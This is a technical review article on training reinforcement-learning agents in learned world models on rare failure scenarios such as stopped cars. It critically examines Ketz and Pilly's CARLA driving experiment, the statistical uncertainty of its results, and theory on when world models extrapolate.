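# Training reinforcement-learning agents on failure scenarios generated by a learned world model, and how well they generalise

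## World models, simulated failures and the two kinds of generalisation

A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict what an agent, such as a robot or a self-driving car, will observe next if it takes a given action. Because its predictions respond to actions, the agent can use it as a simulator to practise in. This is attractive because the failures that matter most are rare in the data agents learn from. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2025 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). Waymo (2025) put the frequency of the unusual and difficult road situations in its public dataset, *WOD-E2E*, below 0.03%.

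Engineers also can't easily stage the events missing from the logs. Accidents and near-misses endanger lives and are hard to reproduce on purpose, according to *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025). Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) add cost and legal constraints to these obstacles in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. The same difficulty applies to household robots. To test whether a robot will put plastic on a stove or leave broken glass on the floor, someone has to set up the scene, which can endanger the robot and the people near it, as the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) point out in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*.

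Rarity also makes training noisier. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, the direction in which to change its parameters (the gradient). *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) defines the rarity of dangerous events as $r = -\log_{10} P(B)$, where $P(B)$ is the probability that an example is dangerous, and proves that the ordinary gradient estimate has at least $10^r$ times the variance of an estimate that leaves out uneventful examples. At a frequency of 0.03%, that is a factor of about 3,300. The proof assumes that uneventful examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average and that the size of a gradient does not depend on whether the event was dangerous, which Liu and Feng expect to hold roughly at the start of training. Discarding uneventful examples removes the noise, but it can't supply a failure that nobody recorded. The problem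 grows as systems improve, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

### Learning from trial, error and recordings

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent receives an observation, its policy (the part that chooses actions) picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, a number that scores the step. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to raise the expected sum of rewards,

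$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the driving experiment of Ketz and Pilly (2022), in *Concept-Modulated Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rapid Generalization*, for instance, the reward rose with progress towards the destination and fell with collision damage and with straying onto the pavement or into the opposite lane.

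An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes, which on real hardware take time, cost money and are sometimes dangerous. Offline reinforcement learning avoids these mistakes by training the agent on a fixed set of recorded interactions, with no further contact with the environment. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes the main challenge of this approach as generalising to states that differ from the recorded ones. Failures missing from the recordings are examples of such states.

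A recording shows only what followed the action the agent took, not what would have followed a counterfactual action, a different one from the same starting point. Model-free methods learn a policy or a table of action values directly from the recorded steps and have no simulator in which to try the alternative. Model-based methods first learn how the environment responds to actions and can then predict what the alternative would have led to, though the prediction may be wrong. The survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, gives the example of asking what would happen if the car turned left instead of right.

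### The training loop

Training a policy inside a world model goes roughly as follows.

1. Engineers record an agent in the real environment. For each step they store the observation, the action, the reward and whether the episode ended.
2. An encoder learns to compress each observation $o_t$ into a short list of numbers $z_t$, and a transition model learns to predict the next list from the current one and the action, $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$. Further outputs usually predict the reward and the end of the episode.
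3. The designers pick a real frame from the recorded data and start an imagined rollout from it: the policy chooses an action, the world model supplies the consequence, the policy responds to that, and so on for a set number of steps.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the imagined reward.
5. The designers put the finished policy into the real environment and measure how it does.

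The policy in this loop maximises the return the model predicts, $\hat{J}(\pi)$, not the real return $J(\pi)$. When $\hat{J}$ rises, the policy may have become better at the task, or it may have come to prefer behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong, which is called model exploitation. A related defect is optimism bias, a world model's tendency to predict success for actions that fail. Real improvement and these errors look the same inside the model, so distinguishing them requires a test in the original environment.

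Schmidhuber proposed training controllers with a predictive network in 1990, but the design that most later work refers to is that of Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. It has three parts. V, a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them), turns each video-game frame into a short vector $z_t$. M, a recurrent network with a running memory $h_t$, predicts the next vector. Because one action can have several outcomes, M outputs a probability distribution, a weighted mixture of bell curves, and a "temperature" setting makes the draws from it more or less random. C, the controller, is the policy, a single linear layer:

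$$a_t = W_c\,[z_t\; h_t] + b_c.$$

In *World Models*, an earlier and longer version of the paper, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used about 4.3 million parameters in V, 422,000 in M and only 867 in C for a car-racing game. C was small enough to train with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants of the controller and creates new ones from those that score best.

In the car-racing experiment, the controller trained in the real game and used the world model only for compact features. The second experiment used a task based on the shooter *Doom*, in which the player has to dodge fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived. Ha and Schmidhuber trained M to predict the player's death as well as the next frame, then trained C entirely inside M. The controller survived an average of 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the actual game, above the 750 needed to solve the task.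 At lower temperatures, however, controllers learned to exploit flaws in the model.

This result was striking, but it provides little evidence about rare failures because deaths were common in M's training data. The recordings came from random play, and a random player of this game lasts about 210 of a possible 2,100 steps.

### What current video models change

Later world models replaced the recurrent network with transformers, the architecture behind large language models, or with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image or video. Robotics now commonly uses action-conditioned video models, which take recent camera images and a planned sequence of movements and generate the camera images that should follow. For example, the Gemini Robotics Team further trained Google's Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings so that it could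 continue a scene from a starting image and a list of future robot poses. They used the resulting model to evaluate policies, not to train them.

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) did train a policy in such a model. Their world model has 600 million parameters and was trained on a large pool of data from many robots, so a rollout can begin from almost any image that resembles that data. The policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large pretrained network that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements, whereas the 2018 design used a linear layer. The reward comes from a separate vision-language model, GPT-4o, which labels the task in each generated video as done or not done. The reward can therefore be wrong because of errors in the video or in GPT-4o's label.

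The update works by comparison. From one starting image the policy makes a group of eight imagined attempts with rewards $r_k$, and each attempt receives the score

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts get the same mark, every score is zero, and Sharma and colleagues discard such groups. This matters for failure training. A world model that turns every attempt at a dangerous task into a success doesn't merely mislead the policy; under this rule it teaches nothing at all about that danger.

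### Learned models and hand-built simulators

Programmers write the rules of a hand-built simulator. In CARLA, a driving simulator that many of the experiments use, a designer can put a stopped car 10 m ahead and the program will compute the collision from geometry and speed, however rare that situation is in traffic. A world model has no such rule, so it can predict a crash only to the extent that it learned in training what happens when the car in front fills more and more of the image.

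Despite this reliability, hand-built simulators have drawbacks. Somebody has to model every object, soft materials and people are hard to simulate, and matching the look of real camera images can take months of expert work, as the Gemini Robotics Team note. Policies can also come to rely on patterns peculiar to one simulator. In *Fail2Drive* (2026), a test of driving systems in CARLA, all four systems relied on such patterns, including the simulator's standard cones and vehicle shapes, and had trouble with other kinds of obstacles. A video model can start from a photograph and generate realistic images. It is unclear whether its physics is any better, as Sharma and colleagues concede, because video models hallucinate.

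Many experiments use both a hand-built simulator and a learned one. The "real environment" was a game for Ha and Schmidhuber and CARLA for Ketz and Pilly. These hand-built programs supplied the recordings and the final test, while the agents practised in a network trained on those recordings. Success in such experiments shows that skills transfer from the learned model to the simulator it was trained on, but does not yet show that they transfer to the real world.

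### Five ways to produce a failure

A world model trained on ordinary recordings will mostly generate ordinary rollouts. Researchers have found several ways to make it generate failures, or to find failures to train it on.

- They start from a recorded failure, as Ketz and Pilly did when they fed their model ten consecutive frames from a logged encounter with a stopped car and let the rollout continue from there.
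- They edit the starting image, as the Gemini Robotics Team did when they used an image generator to add hazards to a picture of a robot's table.
- They perturb the actions, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, did when they took successful robot recordings and altered the movements from a chosen moment on, for instance so that the gripper let go too early.
- They steer the model's random noise, as Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, did when they adjusted the noise from which a diffusion model starts until the video showed an event they had named, such as a spill.
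- They search for situations that the agent finds hard, as Güzel and colleagues did by replaying the starting states that promised the most learning, and Seyam and colleagues by looking for manoeuvres of another car that would make one particular driving system crash.

These methods require very different things of the world model. An image editor can draw a knife on the table, but the world model still has to predict what happens when the gripper closes on the blade. Steering the noise works because, with the images and actions fixed, the starting noise alone determines which future a diffusion model generates. Steering can therefore produce only futures within the model support, the range of outcomes to which the model gives non-negligible probability. If the training data left spills out of that range, steering can't produce a plausible one. Xu and colleagues relied on the world model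 least. They carried out every altered movement in a simulator or on a robot arm, since some alterations turn out to be harmless, and used the true outcomes to retrain the world model. This requires real trials, which the world model was supposed to reduce.

Güzel and colleagues search for starting states using a score that counts only moments that went better than the agent expected, so it favours instructive situations, which aren't necessarily dangerous. Methods that push a generator towards hazards may keep producing the same few hazards. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) raises this concern about coverage.

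### One-shot and zero-shot generalisation

Suppose a self-driving car has no experience of a vehicle standing still just ahead of it. Its designers pick hitting a stopped car 10 m ahead as a specified failure case, which is a failure chosen in advance. They record this failure once, on one road, and let the policy practise in imagined rollouts that start from the recording. If the car then avoids a stopped car at 10 m on the same road, it has achieved one-shot generalisation, which is success on a failure case after a single recorded example of it. "One-shot" refers to the number of recordings, and the policy may have practised on thousands of imagined versions of the event.

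Now the designers move the stopped car to 5 m, or leave it at 10 m and choose a road where they never recorded the failure. Success in either case is zero-shot generalisation, because the agent has had no recorded example of the situation. The example comes from Ketz and Pilly's experiment, with roads standing for their starting points, and they use the two terms in this way. The shorter distance tests whether the policy can adapt its reaction, while the new road tests whether it reacts to the car or to the buildings behind it in the recording. A policy could easily pass one test and fail the other, so a claim of "zero-shot" success means little unless the reader knows what changed.

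A strict test must hold the new situation out of all training data, including the world model's. This is easy to guarantee for a small world model trained on a few hundred drives, but not for one pretrained on vast amounts of video, which may well include rear-end collisions. The situation is then new only to the policy, and apparent extrapolation may be recall of the world model's training data.

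### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can establish when errors in a model must affect the policy and how much harm they can do, but only under assumptions that a video model may not satisfy. In games and driving simulators, researchers have access to the true rules, so they can hold out a level or a hazard, repeat a test hundreds of times and compare the imagined outcome with the actual one. Such experiments are the best way to learn why generalisation improves, but they are poor evidence of whether the improvement would carry over to real roads.

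Tests on physical robots settle that last point for the tasks attempted, but they involve few trials. Sharma and colleagues ran each policy 50 times per task, which is enough to detect a large gain but far too few to measure a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts. World models can also be tested without a policy, by comparing predicted and executed outcomes for the same actions. This can expose optimism bias before any agent has trained on it, but it can't show how much a given error would hurt a policy.

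Deployed driving systems face the real distribution of failures, which is what ultimately matters. But a company changes many parts of its system at once, so it is hard to attribute a fall in crashes to training in a world model. Failures are also so rare that Liu and Feng estimate it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving on ordinary roads to evaluate a vehicle's safety.

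## A driving experiment with one recorded example of each failure

A simulator avoids both difficulties, because engineers can change one part of the training at a time and stage the same near-crash as often as they like. Ketz and Pilly, at HRL Laboratories, used the CARLA driving simulator this way in 2022. They recorded one encounter with a stopped car at each of five starting points, let a driving agent practise from those recordings in a world model, and then measured how often it avoided hitting a stopped car.

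They ran the experiment because designers can't list every failure that might occur on the road. They tested for two kinds of improvement. Unspecified generalisation means driving better in general, including on new routes, from the same limited experience. Specified generalisation means doing better in one scenario that the designers chose, after brief exposure to it. Driving improved in the chosen scenario but not in general.

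### How the concepts enter the world model

The world model follows Ha and Schmidhuber's design with a few changes. An encoder with three convolutional layers compresses each camera image into 64 numbers, $z_t$. A recurrent network reads $z_t$, and the designers join its output to the chosen action $a_t$ to form a vector $x_t$. A final layer turns $x_t$ into a probability distribution over the next compressed image:

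$$P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) = \sum_i \Pi_i(x_t)\, N\big(\mu_i(x_t), \sigma_i(x_t)\big).$$

Each $N$ is a bell curve with its own mean and width, and $\Pi_i$ is its weight. If the car ahead may either pull away or stay put, a mixture can give each outcome its own curve, whereas a single curve would centre between the two.

The model also predicts the reward and the end of the episode, so training minimises the sum of three errors,

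$$L = L_{GMM} + L_{MSE} + L_{BCE},$$

where the first term is large when the model gave a low probability to the image that followed, the second is the squared error in the reward, and the third penalises wrong predictions about the end of the episode.

The model described so far is a standard world model. Ketz and Pilly added "concepts", groups of image patches that influence the policy's choice of action.

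1. They disturbed parts of each recorded image and measured how much the policy's output changed. This gives every pixel a saliency score.
2. They set to zero every score less than two standard deviations above the mean, joined the remaining pixels into connected patches, and dropped patches covering less than 1% of the image.
3. For each patch they made a copy of the image that kept the patch in its original position and replaced everything else with a uniform background.
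4. They ran these copies through the encoder and sorted the results into 10 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points around a set of centres.
5. They then trained the transition model with ten extra inputs, which describe how close the current image is to each cluster centre.

The nearest centre gets the value 1 and the farthest gets 0. If $d_k$ is the distance to centre $k$, the simplest rescaling with those end points is

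$$c_k = 1 - \frac{d_k - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}.$$

Judging by sample images, four of the clusters seemed to represent normal driving, crossing the centre line, an oncoming obstacle, and drifting into the left lane. Ketz and Pilly chose 10 clusters using a rough rule of thumb and did not explore how much the number matters.

The ten numbers may help by making some of the information in $z_t$ easier to use. They add no new information, because they are a function of $z_t$, which the transition model already receives. But a network trained on only a few hundred episodes might not learn which combinations of the 64 numbers indicate an obstacle, and the distance to an "obstacle" cluster is one such combination.

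With this rescaling, however, an image far from all ten centres still gets a 1 for the nearest, so the concepts can't be used to detect an unfamiliar scene. This might help when the scene is a stopped car and the nearest cluster contains obstacles, but it would hurt if the nearest cluster were normal driving.

The method can also find only concepts that already influence the policy. If a policy hit stopped cars because it ignored them, the pixels showing those cars would get low saliency scores and form no cluster. The cluster of oncoming obstacles suggests that this policy did respond to obstacles of some kind.

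The concepts go into the world model but not into the policy. The policy is a small network that takes the 64 numbers for the current image, has one hidden layer of 512 units and picks one of nine actions. Agents that practised with and without concepts therefore have the same architecture and the same inputs at test time, and differ only in what they learned. Unlike Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, the policy has no memory, so it must react to a car ahead based on a single image, with no direct information about how fast the gap is closing.

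### Three agents and five recordings

The recordings came from a randomly initialised reinforcement-learning agent that drove in CARLA for 130,000 steps, from five starting points, each with a fixed destination. Episodes lasted at most 300 steps. The first 100,000 steps served as training data, and the error on the last 30,000 determined when to stop training the encoder and the transition model.

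The reward at each step was

$$r_t = 1000\,\Delta_d + 0.05\,\Delta_v - 0.00002\,\Delta_c - 2\,\Delta_s - 2\,\Delta_o,$$

where $\Delta_d$ is the reduction in distance to the destination in kilometres, and the other terms are the increases in speed (km/h), collision damage, overlap with the pavement and overlap with the opposite lane. One metre of progress earns 1 point, and it takes 50,000 units of damage to cancel that. Unless a collision produces very large damage figures, the agent probably loses more from the delay than from the impact.

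Ketz and Pilly compared three agents. The model-free agent trained for 100,000 steps in CARLA. The plain world-model agent began as a copy of the model-free agent and trained for another million imagined steps. The concept agent did the same in the world model with the ten extra inputs. For the imagined training, they cut the limit on the size of each policy update to a tenth of its former value so that the policy would change only slowly.

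Ketz and Pilly then staged the failure by making a vehicle appear 10 m ahead at the start of an episode and stand still for about five seconds. The original recordings contained no example of an obstacle so close. They chose this case because it resembles what they describe, citing a study for NHTSA, as the most common scenario leading to car crashes. They recorded one such episode at each of the five training starting points, then trained the two world-model agents further on imagined rollouts that all started from these recordings. The world model received the recorded images and actions for the first ten frames, and the rollout then ran until the model's end-of-episode output exceeded 0.5.

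The five recordings served only as starting points, and neither the encoder nor the transition model was trained on them. The world model therefore had to predict what would happen to a car 10 m from an obstacle using what it had learned from other situations, and a network's predictions can be badly wrong for inputs unlike its training data. Although the training data lacked this particular arrangement of cars, it came from an untrained driver that presumably hit things fairly often, and the recorded reward included the resulting damage.

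Later work gives some reason to doubt that world models handle this well by default. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) found that existing driving world models rarely generate a collision that appears in the recording, and *SAFER* (2026) includes failures in the world model's training data.

### Gains in the chosen scenario only

In the general driving test, the agents drove from the five training starting points and from five held-out ones. The failure tests used the same starting points, with the stopped car at 10 m or 5 m, and counted an episode as a success if the agent did not hit the car.

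| Test | New relative to the recorded failures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| General driving, training and held-out starting points | Not applicable | No significant difference among the three agents |
| Stopped car at 10 m, training starting points | Nothing | Concept agent best |
| Stopped car at 10 m, held-out starting points | Starting point | Concept agent best |
| Stopped car at 5 m, training starting points | Distance | Concept agent best, and about as good as at 10 m |
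| Stopped car at 5 m, held-out starting points | Starting point and distance | No clear difference among the three agents |

Ketz and Pilly plot the success rates with 95% confidence intervals but do not state them in the text, which calls the improvements "dramatic".

In general driving, all three agents did worse from the held-out starting points than from the training ones, and training on a million imagined steps made no significant difference to distance covered or reward. Earlier work on Atari games had found that world models reduce the real experience an agent needs. Ketz and Pilly suggest that driving is more complex than those games and that one camera image reveals less of the situation. They also suspect that their learning algorithm was unstable on imagined data and propose trying a different one.

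A simpler possible explanation is that there was little left to learn from the imagined rollouts in this test, because they started from random moments in the ordinary recordings, on routes the model-free agent had already driven. For the failure training, the designers added new information by choosing a scenario the agent would handle badly and recording it five times. If the original motivation is that nobody can list all the failures, a method that helps only with listed failures doesn't solve the problem, although it may make each one easier to fix.

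In the failure tests, the concept agent coped with either a new starting point or a shorter distance, but showed no clear advantage when both changed at once. These results suggest a limit on how far the skill extends, and fit Ketz and Pilly's conclusion that the method generalises "within some range of previous experiences". However, there were few test episodes, so a modest advantage in the hardest condition could have gone unnoticed.

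The new starting points were also fairly close to the old ones. All ten were in CARLA's Town01. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) used a version of that town with 2.9 km of drivable road, and tested generalisation with a second town and weather conditions missing from the training data. Ketz and Pilly report neither kind of test, so their result provides little evidence about whether the agent would recognise a stopped car in an unfamiliar place.

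The experiment also tested one type of failure, and an agent that learns to avoid a stationary vehicle has not necessarily learned to avoid other obstacles. In *Fail2Drive*, for example, four driving systems had learned to follow vehicles, but this ability did not carry over to pedestrians walking along the road.

### Which comparison is fair

The paper compares the concept agent with both of the others, but the comparison with the model-free agent is less informative. The model-free agent never received the five failure recordings in any form and had no imagined practice, while the concept agent had more than a million steps of it. If the concept agent does better, the experiment can't show whether the reason is the extra data, the extra training or the world model. A fairer model-free baseline would have trained on the five recordings too, perhaps with an algorithm designed for fixed data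 sets or with randomly shifted copies of the images. Ketz and Pilly discuss both techniques as related work but did not run them on this task.

The plain world-model agent is a much better control. It started from the same policy as the concept agent and practised from the same recordings with the same learning algorithm, and its world model lacked only the ten concept inputs. The paper's main finding is the concept agent's advantage over this agent.

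The experiment shows only that one kind of world model gave better practice than another. Comparing the plain world-model agent with the model-free one would show whether practice in an ordinary world model helps at all, but the results section lists the concept agent as best and doesn't rank the other two. If the plain agent gained little, a standard world model started from recordings of a failure was not enough, and the benefit depended on a modification tested in one set of experiments.

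It's also unclear which part of the modification mattered. Ketz and Pilly believe the concepts are useful because the images are filtered by saliency. Clustering the unfiltered images and using the distances to those clusters instead would test this, but they leave that to future work. Without that test, the gain might come from any ten summary numbers, whether or not they reflect the policy's attention.

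Some of the clusters look meaningful, but that doesn't help much either. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested explanations that researchers had derived from saliency maps of game-playing agents. They found that these explanations were often subjective and unfalsifiable, and recommended using the maps to explore hypotheses rather than as explanations. The concepts could improve the world model's predictions even if their labels were wrong, but the labels are not evidence of any improvement.

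The paper lists better predictions by the world model among its contributions, but reports results only for the agents' driving. Ketz and Pilly hypothesise that concepts make the imagined video more realistic and suggest testing this with a standard measure of video quality. A measure of realism wouldn't be enough, because the policy depends on the model predicting a crash when the car would have crashed and no crash when it would have stopped in time.

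Without such a check, the result could also be explained by a concept model that predicted collisions too often. The policy would then learn to drive too cautiously and would rarely hit a stopped car. Success in the test meant only that the agent did not hit the obstacle, so an agent that stayed where it was or mounted the pavement would also have passed.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found this problem in driving agents in another simulator, MetaDrive. Their method reduced the rate of catastrophic episodes from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest setting, but the agent incurred no collision cost and earned almost no reward in 28.6% of episodes, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. They conclude that passive driving may explain part of the improvement.

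Ketz and Pilly's results suggest that the concept agent did not simply learn never to move. An agent that never moved would have avoided the car in every condition, including at 5 m from the held-out starting points, where the concept agent had no clear advantage. But an agent that stopped whenever the image resembled one of the five recordings would fit the results quite well. A good driver also stops for a stopped car, so what matters is whether the agent then drives on. Finding out would require the distance covered and the reward in the failure tests, or a repeat of the general driving test after the failure training. The paper reports these measures only for the agents before that training. Because the later practice started only from failures, the agents could also have forgotten some of their ordinary driving. Ketz and Pilly acknowledge this risk when they recommend combining the method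 with techniques against forgetting.

The term "one-shot" could also mislead, because there was one recording per starting point but the same policy practised from all five. The policy therefore saw five examples of a stopped car at 10 m, each against a different background, which could have helped it respond to the car rather than the scenery. Similarly, the "zero-shot" result at new starting points means success after five examples elsewhere. A strict one-shot test would train the agent on a single recording from one starting point and test it at the other nine.

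### How uncertain the success rates are

Each agent type made five attempts from each of five starting points in each of three training runs, which is 75 episodes. If these were independent and the true success rate were 50%, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{75}} \approx 0.058,$$

and the 95% margin about 11 percentage points either way. The margin for the difference between two such agents is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 16 points. So even under favourable assumptions, the concept agent would need a lead of roughly 16 points over the plain one before chance became an unlikely explanation.

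The assumptions are too favourable, because the episodes aren't independent. Five attempts by the same policy from the same starting point share a road, an obstacle and any flaw in the policy. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022) reports that CARLA isn't completely deterministic, so the attempts aren't exact copies either. If all five always ended the same way, the 75 episodes would contain only 15 independent results and the margin would be 25 points. The true margin is somewhere between that and the figure that assumes independence.

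Experiments with a physical robot arm give an idea of how strong this dependence can be. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested the same trained policies twice on the same ten placements of an object. In the pairs of tests with any success, the second attempt at a placement succeeded in 39 of the 56 cases where the first had succeeded and in 23 of the 44 where the first had failed.

Variation between training runs is probably the bigger problem. Neural networks start from random weights and receive their examples in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce quite different drivers. Codevilla and colleagues trained one model 12 times on the same CARLA data and found that its success rate varied by up to 42%. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020) found that the best of five runs of the same type of model averaged twice the success rate of the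 worst, and that randomness in training mattered more than randomness in the simulator.

Both of those studies trained agents to imitate recorded driving, but reinforcement learning shows the same pattern. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated an identical set-up, the overall rate of catastrophic episodes differed by 7 to 8 percentage points, and the rates for individual runs in the easiest setting ranged from 8% to 50%.

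The spread isn't always so wide. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), the success rates of three training runs on each of four simulated robot tasks were within 10 points of one another, though all were above 80%, which leaves less room to differ. The paper also makes the general point that an interval computed from one policy's test trials describes the uncertainty about that policy, not how much another training run would differ.

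A rough calculation shows what this could mean for Ketz and Pilly's experiment. Suppose the true success rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, slightly less than the 12 to 13 that Tetteh and Fleming measured (their figure includes some noise from the test episodes). The standard error of an average over three runs is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{3} + 5.8^2} \approx 8.2 \text{ points},$$

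which gives a margin of 16 points for a single agent instead of 11. Even this treats the spread as known. Anyone who has to estimate it from only three runs should multiply the standard error by 4.3 instead of 1.96, the usual correction for so small a sample, and the margin becomes about 35 points.

Ketz and Pilly computed their confidence intervals by bootstrapping, or repeatedly sampling from the observed results to see how much the average varies. They don't say whether they sampled whole training runs or individual episodes. If they sampled episodes, the intervals leave out the variation between runs and are too narrow. Tetteh and Fleming sampled training runs for this reason.

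The concept agent did better in three of the four failure conditions, but this doesn't make up for the small sample. The same trained agents were tested in all four, so a lucky set of training runs would have raised the success rate in several conditions together. The three runs may also have shared a single concept model and a single plain one, because the failure training started from existing world models. The comparison would then rest on one world model of each kind, and repeating the policy training could not show whether the concept model was better because of the concepts or because its own training happened to go well.

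### No replication so far

More training runs would settle much of this, and the experiment is small by current standards. But Ketz and Pilly have not revised the paper since posting it on 7 September 2022, and there appears to be no published replication or direct follow-up.

*Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) is probably the closest later work. It also uses the policy's sensitivity to parts of the image to improve a world model, but it changes how much each pixel counts in training instead of giving the model extra inputs, so that the model uses its limited capacity on the objects that affect the policy's actions. The method was developed to address distraction rather than failure.

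The experiment was designed to test whether a world model would waste capacity on a complicated, predictable background that is irrelevant to the task.

Hutson and colleagues' results suggest that saliency alone is unreliable. In a simulated running task with a distracting background, weighting pixels by their influence on the policy raised the average score from 158 to 379. Without the distraction, the score fell from 521 to 418, although the runs varied so much that this drop may be chance. The full method, which also averages the weights over whole objects and discourages the encoder from storing information about the agent's previous action, scored 383 with the distraction and 712 without it. When the encoder was discouraged from storing the previous action, adding raw saliency weights lowered the score with distractions from 324 to 188, and only averaging over objects reversed the loss.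 Hutson and colleagues had introduced the averaging because pixel-level scores are noisy. Ketz and Pilly dealt with noise more crudely, by discarding weak scores and small patches, but without a comparison with unfiltered images, we can't tell whether that was enough.

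## Theory: predicting outside the data, and how errors reach the agent

Ketz and Pilly's world model had to predict what happens to a car 10 m from an obstacle, although its training data contained no obstacle that close. We can work out mathematically what the training data must contain for a correct prediction to be possible, and how much an incorrect prediction can harm the agent, but not whether this particular network predicted correctly.

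### Recordings with one action per situation

Suppose a fleet of cars always brakes for a stationary vehicle and never hits one. A world model can fit all their recordings equally well by learning that braking prevents a collision or by learning that stationary vehicles never lead to collisions, whatever the car does. The two rules give different predictions only when the car keeps going, which no car in the fleet did.

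Xu and colleagues give a short proof of the general point. Let $x$ be the context (the recent observations and the task), $a$ the action and $y$ the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the context always determines the recorded action, so that $a = \pi(x)$. Take any predictor $f(x, a)$ and define another that ignores the action:

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)).$$

The two predictors give the same output on every recorded example, so they have the same error on the data. More recordings of the same kind would not distinguish them.

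The proof shows that a model can fit such data without using the action, but a trained network may still use it. A network uses the same parameters in many situations, so it may learn on open roads that accelerating closes gaps and apply this when approaching a stationary car. Real recordings also rarely fit the assumption of one action per situation exactly, because drivers brake late or choose differently on different days. Ketz and Pilly recorded an agent that began untrained and presumably tried many actions in similar places. Skilled drivers vary their actions less, so their recordings may reveal less about the alternatives than those of clumsy drivers.

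A matched pair of recordings breaks the tie. If the data contain one action that succeeded and another that failed from the same context, a predictor that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success, and it can do no better than 50%. Xu and colleagues measure error by the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The loss on such a pair is then at least $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$. If the predictor uses the action, and its log-odds of success for the two actions differ by $\Delta$, the loss can fall to

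$$2\log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta/2}\right),$$

which is about 0.10 when $\Delta = 6$.

With $m$ pairs among $n$ examples, ignoring the action adds at least $(2m/n)\log 2$ to the average loss. Ten pairs among 10,000 examples add only 0.0014, so a few matched failures in a large data set do little to make the network use the action. Exact pairs are also an idealisation for physical robots, which never start from exactly the same state twice.

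Failures can also mislead a model when they aren't matched with safe outcomes in similar conditions. If all the recorded crashes happened in fog and all the safe drives in sunshine, a model can fit the data by predicting a crash whenever there is fog. It then predicts more failures than before but is no better at judging whether braking is safer than continuing.

### New combinations of familiar parts

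A world model can predict an unrecorded situation correctly if the situation consists of familiar parts that affect one another in familiar ways. In *MoCoDA*, Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022) work out when this holds. They describe the state and the action by a set of variables, such as the position of each object. Each variable's next value depends on some of the current variables, called its parents. The dynamics are factored if each variable has only a few parents. For example, a car's next position depends on its speed and steering but not on a van parked two streets away. The dynamics are locally factored if the parents can change from one region of the state space to another. For example, two cars may move independently until they touch, after which the motion of each depends on both.

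A model that learns each part separately needs enough examples of every setting of a variable's parents, but not of every combination of all the variables. Let $|S|$ be the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions, $k$ the number of parts and $m$ the number of regions with different parents. Leaving out factors that both formulas share, Pitis and colleagues find that the number of examples needed grows as

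$$m k^2\left(\frac{|S|^2|A|}{m^2}\right)^{1/k} \quad\text{instead of}\quad |S|^2|A|.$$

For example, three objects with 100 possible positions each give a million states. With eight actions, the unfactored expression comes to 8 trillion, while the factored one comes to 180,000 with a single region and 720,000 with 64 regions. The formulas contain an unknown constant, so these aren't estimates of how many recordings an engineer would need, but the unfactored value is about 11 million times the larger factored one.

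The guarantee covers a new situation only if the recordings contain enough examples of each parent setting within it. If they show stationary cars on dry roads and braking on wet ones, a factored model can combine the two and predict how the gap to a stationary car closes on a wet road. A collision is harder to predict because each vehicle's motion then depends on both vehicles, which together form a new set of parents. If no vehicles touch in the recordings, the model has no examples of what an impact does. It might still predict correctly up to contact, and a designer could write a rule that counts contact as a failure. That rule would work for a stopped car, but not for failures that consist of an unfamiliar interaction, such as a robot's gripper crushing a soft object.

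Policies don't gain this ability automatically. In pool, two distant balls roll independently for now, but the best shot depends on both because they may collide later. Pitis and colleagues therefore train the policy on data generated with the world model. They sample new combinations of familiar parent settings, use the model to predict one step from each, and run an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm on the results.

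Pitis and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table with a hook. In every recording, the arm swept one box and left the other in the middle. With one offline algorithm, the policy succeeded in 0.7% of attempts when it learned from the recordings alone and in 38.7% when it also learned from the new combinations. The rate rose to 84.0% when they adjusted the combinations to cover the possible positions of the two boxes more evenly. It was 26.0% with the same adjustment but an unfactored world model. Each figure is an average over only three training runs, but the differences are large compared with the variation between runs.

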